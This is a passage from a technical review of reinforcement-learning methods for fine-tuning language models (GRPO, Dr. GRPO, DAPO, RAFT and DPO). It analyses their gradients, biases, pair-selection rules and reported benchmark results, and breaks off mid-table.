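Dr. GRPO also changes the factor 1/Lᵢ, which averages over the tokens of each output, by replacing Lᵢ with a constant such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. With the original factor, if two correct outputs have the same advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other 400, each token of the short one is pushed up four times as strongly. If both outputs are wrong, each token of the long one is pushed down only a quarter as strongly. The objective therefore favours short answers when they are correct and long answers when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues derive the gradient of expected reward and show that neither the length nor the standard deviation belongs in it.

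The replies of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from the objective. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with an exact checker, using GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under both methods the replies grew as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers at about the same accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO leaves out both divisions, this comparison does not show how much of the effect comes from the division by length alone. They also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

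Other measurements of the length effect differ. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that under GRPO's averaging, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game called Countdown and found that under GRPO it drifted towards short answers, some with no reasoning, when the KL penalty was weak. The two findings are compatible because dividing by answer length favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Which effect dominates may depend on how often the policy is right and on whether the task can be solved without much reasoning.

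### Right-or-wrong rewards

With an exact checker the update takes a simple form. Suppose k of the K outputs are correct. The mean reward is k/K and the standard deviation is √(k(K−k))/K. Every correct output has an advantage of √((K−k)/k) and every wrong one −√(k/(K−k)). Bay and Yearick insert these values into the policy gradient and find that the step is

g = ( √(k(K−k)) / K ) · ( average gradient of correct outputs − average gradient of wrong outputs )

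where each gradient is that of an output's log-probability. The factor in front is the standard deviation itself. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the factor is its square. The identity is exact for any group that contains both correct and wrong outputs, on the first update after sampling, and leaves out the KL term and the division by length.

| Correct outputs out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | GRPO's factor | Dr. GRPO's factor |
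|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Liu and colleagues say the division causes a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. The table shows that this weight is extra only relative to Dr. GRPO. Both methods' factors are largest for an evenly split group, but a group with one success gets 66% of the even group's factor under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick describe the factor as the size of the update. This is strictly true only in their simplest model, where the contrast between correct and wrong outputs always has length one. In a language model, the contrast varies from prompt to prompt.

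For very large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the average success rate p, while GRPO increases the average of 2·arcsin(√p), a curve that is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 6% therefore counts about twice as much under GRPO as raising it from 50% to 51%. Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using Big-Math, which lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on each of 215,608 problems. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supply 24.7% of GRPO's total gradient and 13.9% of Dr. GRPO's. In a simulation with groups of 8, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, so the difficulty bias is fairly small at commonly used group sizes.

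In the same simulation, GRPO raised the hardest quarter of prompts to an average success rate of 99%, against 88% for Dr. GRPO. This is weak evidence for dividing by the standard deviation, because each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning on one prompt could not help or harm another. Dr. GRPO's factor is also at most half of GRPO's for every group, so at the same learning rate it would learn more slowly on all prompts, not just hard ones.

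### Silent groups

If the K outputs are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group is silent. Only the KL term, if there is one, still has a gradient. For a prompt with success rate p, the probability of a silent group is

p^K + (1−p)^K

At p = 0.05 and K = 8 this is 66%. Bay and Yearick also calculated the average over the Big-Math problems:

| Outputs per prompt (K) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
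|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent at a success rate of 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Silent at a success rate of 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| Silent on average over Big-Math | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Bay and Yearick say that 11.2% of the problems would provide no training signal at any group size, because the Llama model solved them in either none or all of 64 attempts. That figure is probably too high, because a large enough group would contain a rare success or failure that 64 attempts missed.

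Groups in which every sample is wrong have no effect in either RAFT or GRPO. RAFT still trains on all-correct groups, but these also have no effect in GRPO, and they become more common as the policy improves. Graded scorers rarely give every sample in a group the same score, so they rarely cause this problem. But because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the effect jumps from zero to full size as soon as the scores differ, even if their spread is only 0.001.

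### DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses silent groups with dynamic sampling. The trainer discards every prompt whose outputs are all correct or all wrong and samples new prompts until the batch is full. If 44% of groups are silent, the trainer has to sample about 1.8 prompts for each one it keeps.

DAPO also changes several other parts of GRPO. It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 to stop the policy's outputs from becoming nearly identical early in training, a change that Xiong and colleagues later borrowed for RAFT++. The tokens that reached the old limit had an average probability below 0.2, which supports the idea that the limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens. The lower limit stays at 0.8, because a looser one would let training push those tokens' probabilities towards zero. DAPO also drops the KL term, and it averages the loss over all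 tokens in the group instead of within each output first, so that every token counts equally. A reply that runs into the length limit is marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound, so the team first excluded such replies from the loss and then added a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 of 20,480 tokens.

The team tested these changes cumulatively, training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 outputs per prompt. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, averaged over 32 attempts.

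| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + exclude outputs that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for long outputs | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model with twice as many training steps. The gain attributed to each addition depends on the order in which they were added, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of one or two points mean little. Dynamic sampling has the largest gain, but it also uses more generated outputs per training step. According to the team, this need not add much time, because the longest replies in a batch largely determine how long generation takes, and training with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy faster.

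Lian's experiments did not reproduce the benefit. On Countdown, with groups of 8, dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step, and accuracy was higher without it. Lian suggests that the rule can remove correct outputs and leave only inferior ones to compare, but DAPO's rule discards whole groups, not single outputs. A simpler possibility is that the small model produced enough mixed groups on this narrow arithmetic game without the extra sampling. One small model on one task is not much evidence against the rule, but it suggests that the eight-point gain depends on the setting.

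### Is the advantage biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that silent groups also bias the baseline in the groups that remain. Over all groups, the average reward is an unbiased estimate of the success rate p. But only mixed groups contribute to training, and their averages are biased towards 50%. With p = 0.05 and K = 8, a mixed group has a success rate of at least one in eight, or 12.5%, and the average across mixed groups is about 15%, three times p. On hard prompts, the advantages are therefore too low on average, and correct outputs get too little credit. On easy prompts they are too high, and wrong outputs get too small a penalty.

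The proof covers rewards of 0 or 1 and advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues show that this division does not remove the bias. They also extend the result to graded rewards between 0 and 1 when the trainer skips groups whose rewards are too close together, provided that skipping them shifts the expected group average. With graded rewards and no such filter, a group would hardly ever fail to provide a training signal, and the bias would be negligible.

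Yang and colleagues state that the bias exists only when silent groups are excluded. It therefore affects training less than the paper's title suggests. In the example, a correct output in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.83 where the true value is 0.95, and a wrong one has −0.145 where the true value is −0.05. The shortfall for correct outputs is the harmless factor of (K−1)/K. The excess penalty for wrong outputs offsets the lack of any penalty in silent groups. Without the division, the average update over all groups is (K−1)/K times the true gradient. Silent groups add nothing to that average, so discarding them and drawing new prompts increases the size of the expected update without changing its direction.

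The proposed fix, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the policy's accuracy over recent batches. If a group's success rate is below this estimate, the method multiplies the advantages of correct outputs by a factor above one and those of wrong outputs by a factor below one. It does the reverse for groups above the estimate. If the running accuracy is 60% and one of a group's eight outputs is correct, the factors are about 1.6 and 0.6, before an overall scaling constant.

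The repair raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. It also helped DAPO and another GRPO variant, and on one benchmark split by difficulty, the improvement was concentrated in the hard problems. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.5 still gave 47.8% on the smaller model, more than half of the gain. Extra weight on rare successes can therefore help, but the gain may not come from correcting the bias, since the same reweighting could help by encouraging exploration on hard prompts even if the original advantages had been exact.

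### How many outputs per prompt

A larger group gives a steadier baseline and makes it less likely that every sample in the group gets the same reward, but each prompt takes more compute. In Lian's GRPO experiments, accuracy improved clearly from K = 2 to K = 4 but only slightly from K = 4 to K = 8. The objective fluctuated less from step to step as the groups grew, and the policy moved further from the reference model when groups were small. A stronger KL penalty reduced that movement, but accuracy was best with β at 0.0075 or 0.01 and much worse at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. With DAPO's loss and no KL penalty, groups of two performed poorly. Lian also cites work arguing that pairs can be enough if the batch contains more prompts, so the choice of K depends on the number of prompts.

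Bay and Yearick calculate how group size affects the average length of GRPO's step. At a success rate of 50%, groups of 8 outputs give 93% of the step from an unlimited group, and groups of 11 give 95%. At a success rate of 5%, groups of 8 give only 54%, and reaching 95% takes 69 outputs. The larger shortfall on hard prompts comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, groups of K outputs give (K−1)/K of the unlimited-group step at every success rate, or 87.5% for groups of 8, although individual steps on hard prompts are still rare and noisy.

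In de Oliveira and colleagues' control tasks, groups of 8 generally did better than larger ones, even after the same number of updates. Their groups combined episodes with different starting positions, so rewards differed partly because of where an episode began, not just how well the policy acted. The outputs in a language model's group all answer the same prompt, so this result is no reason to prefer small groups for language models.

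## Turning scores into preference pairs: DPO

DPO trains on preference pairs, not directly on scores. Each update raises the log-probability of the better output in a pair and lowers that of the other. Rafailov and colleagues designed the method for human comparisons, so a developer who has a scorer must first turn its scores into pairs. Many of DPO's problems in this setting start with that conversion.

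### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, rearranged for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( p_opt(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues insert this into the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers output y⁺ to output y⁻ as

P( y⁺ preferred ) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

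where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss, a lead of 0.7 wins 67% of the time, and a lead of 5 wins 99.3%.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters here. The intractable term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the output, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels. Putting the policy p in place of p_opt leaves

d = β log( p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) )

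loss = −log σ( d )

The quantity d is the implied reward gap, which is how much more reward y⁺ would need than the rejected response for the current policy to be optimal. Minimising the loss fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, with the rewards computed from the policy's own log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality, because any reward function can be written as β log( p / p_ref ) for some policy p, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

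The gradient for one pair is

∇loss = −β · σ( −d ) · [ ∇ log p(y⁺|x) − ∇ log p(y⁻|x) ]

The bracket pushes the two outputs apart with equal weight. The factor σ(−d) is the probability that the implied rewards give to the wrong choice, and it shrinks as the policy separates the pair:

| Implied gap d | Change in log-odds from the reference model, at β = 0.1 | Loss | Weight σ(−d) |
|---|---|---|---|
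| −2 | −20 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the policy orders wrongly thus get nearly full weight, while those it orders correctly by a wide margin get almost none. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

### When a scorer makes the pairs

Suppose many people compared the outputs with rewards 0.9 and 0.2 in the four-sample example, and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. About 67% would choose the better output. Averaged over their votes, the DPO loss is lowest at d = 0.7, the true difference in reward. At β = 0.1, the odds of the better output against the other would then be about 1,100 times the odds under the reference model, the same factor as in the optimal policy.

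A scorer always ranks an output scored 0.9 above one scored 0.2. Because the label is always the same, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as d grows. The pair no longer carries information about the size of the score gap, and β no longer determines where training ends, which now depends largely on the learning rate and the number of steps. A developer could restore the minimum by drawing each label at random, so that the higher-scoring output wins with probability σ(0.7), but this adds noise that the scorer did not have.

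DPO can still work well on a scorer's ordering. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large continue the openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive of two continuations as better. Across 22 training runs with several methods and penalty strengths, DPO reached the highest average reward at every level of KL divergence, ahead even of PPO runs trained directly on the classifier's score.

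### Choosing the pair

The most common rule pairs the highest-scoring of the K outputs with the lowest-scoring. In the four-sample example, it pairs the output that scored 0.9 with the one that scored 0.2 and ignores the other two. At β = 0.1, the first update weights the log-probability gradient of the 0.9 output by 0.05 and that of the 0.2 output by −0.05. The update would be the same if the highest and lowest scores were 0.59 and 0.52.

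Nearly every prompt yields a best and a worst answer, however small the difference, so developers often filter the pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses a judge model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. For general helpfulness, the team kept a prompt only if its best answer scored above 6 and at least 2 points above its worst. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy wouldn't simply learn a length preference. *BEACON* (2025) uses a much looser filter. It pairs the best and worst of 16 outputs and drops a prompt only if all 16 scores are identical.

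An exact checker usually doesn't identify a single best output, so Lanchantin and colleagues pick one correct output and one wrong output at random. Groups whose outputs are all correct or all wrong supply no such pair, so they provide no training signal, just as under GRPO. In their training on a mix of mathematics and general requests, dropping these groups removed about half of the mathematics problems from each batch. They also tried GroupDPO, which pairs every correct output with every wrong one and averages the losses. Validation reward hardly changed, so on this task the outputs that ordinary DPO discards seem to have contained little extra information.

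For graded scores, a similar rule pairs outputs above the group's median with outputs below it. In the example, this gives four pairs, with score gaps of 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. All four outputs contribute, but plain DPO gives the pair 0.6 and 0.5 the same initial weight as the pair 0.9 and 0.2, even though the 0.1 gap may reflect only scorer error.

Drawing more samples does not necessarily improve best-against-worst pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a learned scorer and raised K from 5 to 200 for four language models. Results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests on which a judge model compares replies, fluctuated or declined. They then took 200 samples per prompt and marked seven points in the scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. For each of the four models, they trained a policy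 on each of the 21 possible pairings.

The best results usually came from pairing a reply that scored two standard deviations above the mean with one that scored two below. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these pairs won 48.2% of comparisons after a correction for length, about 3 points more than with the conventional rule. It won only 34.6% when the replies in each pair scored two and one standard deviations above the mean. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring replies gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 replies may be so obviously broken that the policy learns little by avoiding it.

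Their practical recipe pairs the best of all K samples with the worst of a random five. They use the worst of five to approximate a score two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below, so the rejected sample's exact position probably matters less than avoiding the very lowest scores.

The level of the scores matters as well as the gap between them. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of pairs with similar gaps and found that a pair scored 9 and 7 is more useful for training than one scored 3 and 1. Training on pairs whose better output scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher, on average over several benchmarks, than training on pairs whose better output scored 6 or less. DPO therefore shares some of RAFT's weakness on prompts where every output is bad. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical argument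 for using pairs with large gaps in both reward and policy probability, but its theorem concerns how fast training converges, not how good the final policy is.

### Putting the gap back

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the score gap inside the loss as a margin:

loss = −log σ( d − Δ )

where Δ is a constant α times an increasing function of the score gap. Setting α to zero gives back DPO. If Δ is simply the gap, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 starts with a weight of 0.67, and its weight falls to 0.5 only when the implied gap reaches 0.7. The pair 0.6 and 0.5 starts at 0.52 and reaches 0.5 at an implied gap of 0.1. The margin mostly affects how far training separates a pair before losing interest in it, and has less effect on the first step. It doesn't set an upper limit, since the loss still falls beyond Δ.

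Amini and colleagues tested this by steering GPT-2-large towards positive film reviews, with a classifier's score as the reward. They collected the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence. With 5,000 and with 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did. In a second test, on avoiding toxic text, all of the collected runs used the offset with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, and 57% did with 10,000. The drop at 10,000 fits their suggestion that the extra information helps most when pairs are scarce.

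*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) covers SimPO, another popular variant, with the same general formula. But SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, so it does not restore the lost gap.

The gap can also return as a weight on the whole loss. Meng (2026), in *Physio-DPO*, trained a protein model on pairs in which one sequence folds into a more stable, lower-energy structure than the other. The weight is

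λ · σ( ( energy gap − 50 ) / 10 )

so a pair with an energy gap of 20 gets about 5% of the maximum λ, a gap of 50 gets half and a gap of 80 gets 95%. This nearly removes pairs whose difference could be noise, and it keeps a few enormous gaps from dominating. A weight simply proportional to the gap worked less well.

A weight scales a pair's gradient on the shared network, but for any positive weight, the pair's loss still keeps falling as the implied reward gap grows without limit. A margin changes how large that gap must be before the gradient fades.

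### When both probabilities fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred output by 10 nats and that of the rejected output by 38, the difference grows by 28 nats and the loss falls, but the preferred output becomes about 22,000 times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred output's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good outputs, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

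Razin and colleagues found the effect even when they trained each of three models on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, although variants such as "yes" were among the tokens that gained probability.

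They explain this by the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens. The update moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes it, and the remainder can point towards tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

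For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, CHES. It sums the network's internal vectors over each output's tokens, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the preferred output's sum. They trained on 512-pair subsets of one standard preference dataset with different CHES scores, and the preferred outputs' probability always fell more when the score was higher. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall, although earlier work had blamed pairs with a small edit distance.

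They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own replies, but refusal rates fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were already refusals, and a learned scorer had picked the better one. Pairing the best reply with the worst, without requiring a minimum score gap, produces pairs like these whenever a policy is already fairly good. Noise in the scorer was probably not the main cause, since choosing the winner at random gave similar results.

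*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a small language model, the lost probability concentrated on outputs that were already very likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the fall in probability to a few outlier tokens in each reply. In models that process images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the preferred output's implied reward rose briefly and then declined steadily. The effect should do the most harm on tasks with few right answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

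Most repairs protect the preferred output directly. DPO-Positive, which *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses as a comparison, subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ( d − β · λ · max( 0, log( p_ref(y⁺|x) / p(y⁺|x) ) ) )

The penalty is zero unless the preferred output is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. In the example above, with λ = 5, the penalty lowers the difference from 28 nats to −22, so the loss is high again and the gradient raises the probability of the preferred output.

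A simpler repair adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred output. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) does this for video generators, using prediction error in place of log-probability. Plain DPO often collapsed into grid-like blurring, and the extra term stabilised training. By default, the preferred video gets twice the rejected video's weight in the gradient. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes DPO's derivation instead, replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance.

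Choosing better pairs may work better than changing the loss. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates drop. Adding a supervised term to the loss and training on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from a supervised term in their semi-online and online mathematics runs, where the preferred outputs' log-probabilities did not fall much even without it. Fresh sampling alone can't explain this, since the refusal experiment also used the model's own replies. A correct and an incorrect solution may differ more than two refusals do.

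### When the implied gap has no limit

If the scorer always orders a pair the same way, training keeps pushing d upwards. The push weakens as σ(−d) shrinks but never reaches zero, and with enough training the policy fits the pairs while the KL penalty constrains it less. *Identity Preference Optimisation* (IPO), a variant from Azar and colleagues, addresses this. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that IPO controls the gap between the log-ratios instead of letting it grow.

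For a single pair, IPO uses a squared loss that is lowest at d = 0.5, so the gradient now reduces an implied gap of 2. The target is the same whatever the scores were. If the target were instead the score gap, which is 0.7 for the best and worst of the four samples, it would exactly equal the separation in the optimal policy.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the corresponding objective, which is the policy's average chance of beating an output from the sampling distribution, minus a KL penalty. With a consistent scorer and no ties, an output's chance of winning is its quantile F. The solution is therefore p_ref · exp( F/β ) / Z, the usual formula with the quantile in place of the reward. Since F lies between 0 and 1, the relative odds of two outputs can change by a factor of at most exp( 1/β ), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The objective also depends on the sampling distribution,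 so changing the sampler changes the optimal policy.

IPO does not solve displacement. *Preference as Reward* points out that it controls the ratio between two outputs but not how far either one has moved from the reference model, and Razin and colleagues also observed displacement under IPO.

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, treat the shrinking weight itself as the problem, because training stops learning much from pairs that it has separated. After each step, their method adjusts β:

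β_new = β · exp( −η · ( d − d* ) )

where d is now computed from the batch's average log-ratio gap, d* is a target and η sets the speed. If d is above the target, β falls and brings d back down. On AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, this raised the win rate from DPO's 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. Schedules that changed β in a preset way gained at most 1.1 points on the Llama model.

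This has the opposite effect to IPO. DPO applies the KL penalty through the shrinking weight, so lowering β as the policy moves away from the reference model weakens the penalty. Qu and colleagues' gains may therefore come partly from letting the policy move further, which is riskier with a learned scorer.

### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Fixed pairs also go stale. Once the policy has stopped producing the rejected outputs, making them still less likely does nothing about its current mistakes. The remedy is to sample again, and one loop covers all the versions:

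1. Copy the policy's current weights to a generator.
2. Sample K outputs per prompt from the generator, score them and choose the pairs.
3. Update the policy s times on these pairs, then return to step 1.

Offline DPO never returns to step 1, so all outputs can be scored before training begins. If the reference model is fixed, its log-probabilities need to be computed only once. The pairs may come from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred outputs and use it as the reference, so that the reference resembles the model that generated the pairs.

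In online DPO (s = 1), sampling and training have to alternate. In semi-online DPO, the generator can produce all the outputs for the next s updates in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues found semi-online and online DPO about equally good, and both well ahead of offline DPO. Their settings differed by task:

| | Mathematics (exact checker) | General requests (learned scorer) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | random correct against random wrong | best against worst |
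| β | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Semi-online intervals s | 10 and 100 | 5 and 10 |
| Reference model, semi-online and online | reset with the generator | fixed |

An interval of 100 was too unstable with the learned scorer. That run had only 1,000 prompts, so it went through all of them in 32 updates. Fresh outputs also don't guarantee good labels. *D2PO* (2024) notes that the preferences used to train a learned scorer usually come from a fixed distribution, which the policy gradually leaves.

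Resetting the reference model is a separate choice from how often to resample. With a fixed reference, β always sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reference is reset each round, the penalty only limits how far the model moves in that round. If each round reached its optimum, it would reweight the model's distribution by exp(r/β), so T rounds would equal a single round with a penalty of β/T. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would then equal one round at β = 0.01. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves, for a simple linear model, that repeated rounds with a reset reference converge to the highest-reward policy.

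If the reference resets at every update, the policy and the reference are identical whenever DPO computes a gradient. The implied reward gap is then always zero, and every pair has weight β/2. Pairs no longer lose weight as the policy learns to separate them, nothing pulls the policy back towards the starting model, and β only scales the step.

But a fixed reference is not always the safer choice. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online mathematics runs, replies became very short when the reference stayed fixed, and validation reward also fell. Short replies were more often correct early in training, so the preferred outputs tended to be short. A fixed reference can fail to prevent this drift because the DPO loss compares the policy with the reference only through the difference within each pair, which can leave a shift common to both outputs uncorrected.

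## The three updates side by side

### One formula, three sets of weights

For a prompt x with K sampled outputs, RAFT, GRPO and DPO all move the policy in the direction

g = Σᵢ wᵢ · ∇ log p(yᵢ|x)

where wᵢ is a weight that the method computes from the scores. Training makes an output more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* uses a similar formula to compare training methods by where their outputs come from, what scores them and how the algorithm turns scores into weights. In the four-sample example, leaving out clipping, KL terms and division by length, the weights are:

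| Output's score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GRPO | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| DPO, first update (β = 0.1) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DPO, once the implied gap d reaches 2 | −0.012 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

DPO's weights are ±β · σ(−d), which is ±β/2 at the start of training. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) adds DPO in this form to an existing table of training gradients. Small weights don't imply small steps, because the learning rate multiplies every weight and Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels any constant factor. The size of the weights matters less than their pattern within a row and how they vary between prompts and during training.

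RAFT gives each selected output a weight of 1, which makes its update ordinary supervised training. *S-GRPO* (2026) derives the same loss from GRPO's objective by setting the group size and the weight to one and dropping the KL term. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives RAFT a different gradient because it also differentiates through the sampling. This adds a factor of 1 + log p at each reasoning step, where p is the step's probability. The factor is negative when p is below about 37%, so this version would discourage unlikely steps even in correct outputs. Ordinary RAFT treats the selected outputs as fixed data, so it doesn't have this factor.

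Because the methods share a formula, a trainer can mix them by averaging their weights. *LaViDa-R1* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that handles text and images, combining GRPO and training on the best output in equal shares. In the example, the mixture's weights would be −0.7, −0.1, 0.1 and 1.2. Mixing needs no extra samples or scores, and it strengthens the push towards the best output while still penalising the worst.

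### What the weights imply

| | RAFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs used | the best | all, unless every score is equal | the best and the worst |
| Bad outputs | no direct push | pushes down those below average | pushes down the worst |
| Score gaps | only the order counts | relative gaps count, overall spread does not | only the order counts |
| What stops the push | the end of the round, or near-certainty on the kept output | clipping within a batch, or equal scores | σ(−d) shrinks but never reaches zero |

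*DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with an online form of rejection sampling that weights all correct outputs equally and ignores wrong ones. GRPO did better, and the paper attributes this to weights that vary in size and sign. But GRPO's weights came from a reward model's graded scores, so the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from penalising bad outputs.

GRPO's and DPO's weights sum to zero, while RAFT's sum to one. If all four outputs open with the same sentence, RAFT makes that sentence more likely, but under GRPO and DPO its gradient contributions cancel. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO's gradient is less noisy because of this cancellation, more than because of an accurate baseline. Suppose the gradients of correct and wrong outputs have equal variance and a correlation of ρ. Their difference has 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the correct output's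 gradient alone. At ρ = 0.9 this is a fifth, but below ρ = 0.5 the subtraction adds noise. The argument therefore requires strongly correlated gradients, which are plausible when one model writes all the outputs for the same prompt.

A scorer's mistake also affects the three updates differently. Suppose the scorer wrongly gave the third output 0.95 instead of 0.6. RAFT would train only on that output and DPO would mark it as preferred, so the output that should have scored highest would get no weight in either. GRPO's weights would become −1.43, −0.45, 1.02 and 0.86, so it would still strongly reinforce that output. Mistakes in the middle of the ranking affect only GRPO. If the scorer swapped the 0.5 and the 0.6, two small GRPO weights would change sign, while the RAFT and DPO updates would stay the same. None of the methods accounts for uncertainty in the scores, and *DeepSeekMath* notes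 that even PRM800K, a carefully labelled set of reasoning steps, has about 20% wrong labels.

### A GRPO step as an average over pairs

With an exact checker, GRPO's step follows the average gradient of the correct outputs minus that of the wrong ones, as Bay and Yearick found. A difference between two averages equals the average difference over all pairs, so if k of the K outputs are correct,

g = ( √(k(K−k)) / K ) · average over correct–wrong pairs of [ ∇ log p(y⁺|x) − ∇ log p(y⁻|x) ]

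The bracket is the same as in DPO's gradient. With two correct outputs out of eight, GRPO averages it over 12 pairs and multiplies the average by 0.43, while DPO multiplies each pair's bracket by β · σ(−d). Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*. The updates in GroupDPO, the all-pairs version of DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues tried, therefore start in exactly the same direction as GRPO's on each prompt, provided the policy still equals the reference model.

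With fresh samples, RAFT also shares this direction on average. The gradient of log p averages zero over the policy's own outputs, so the average gradient of wrong outputs points exactly opposite to that of correct ones. Pushing correct outputs up, pushing wrong ones down and doing both all have the same expected direction, which is the gradient of the prompt's success rate. For a single prompt, the methods then differ only in noise and step size. Across prompts, they also differ in how much each one counts. The table shows the multiplier on the gradient of the success rate at K = 8, relative to a prompt that the policy solves half the time:

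| First update after sampling | Solved 5% of the time | Solved 50% | Solved 95% |
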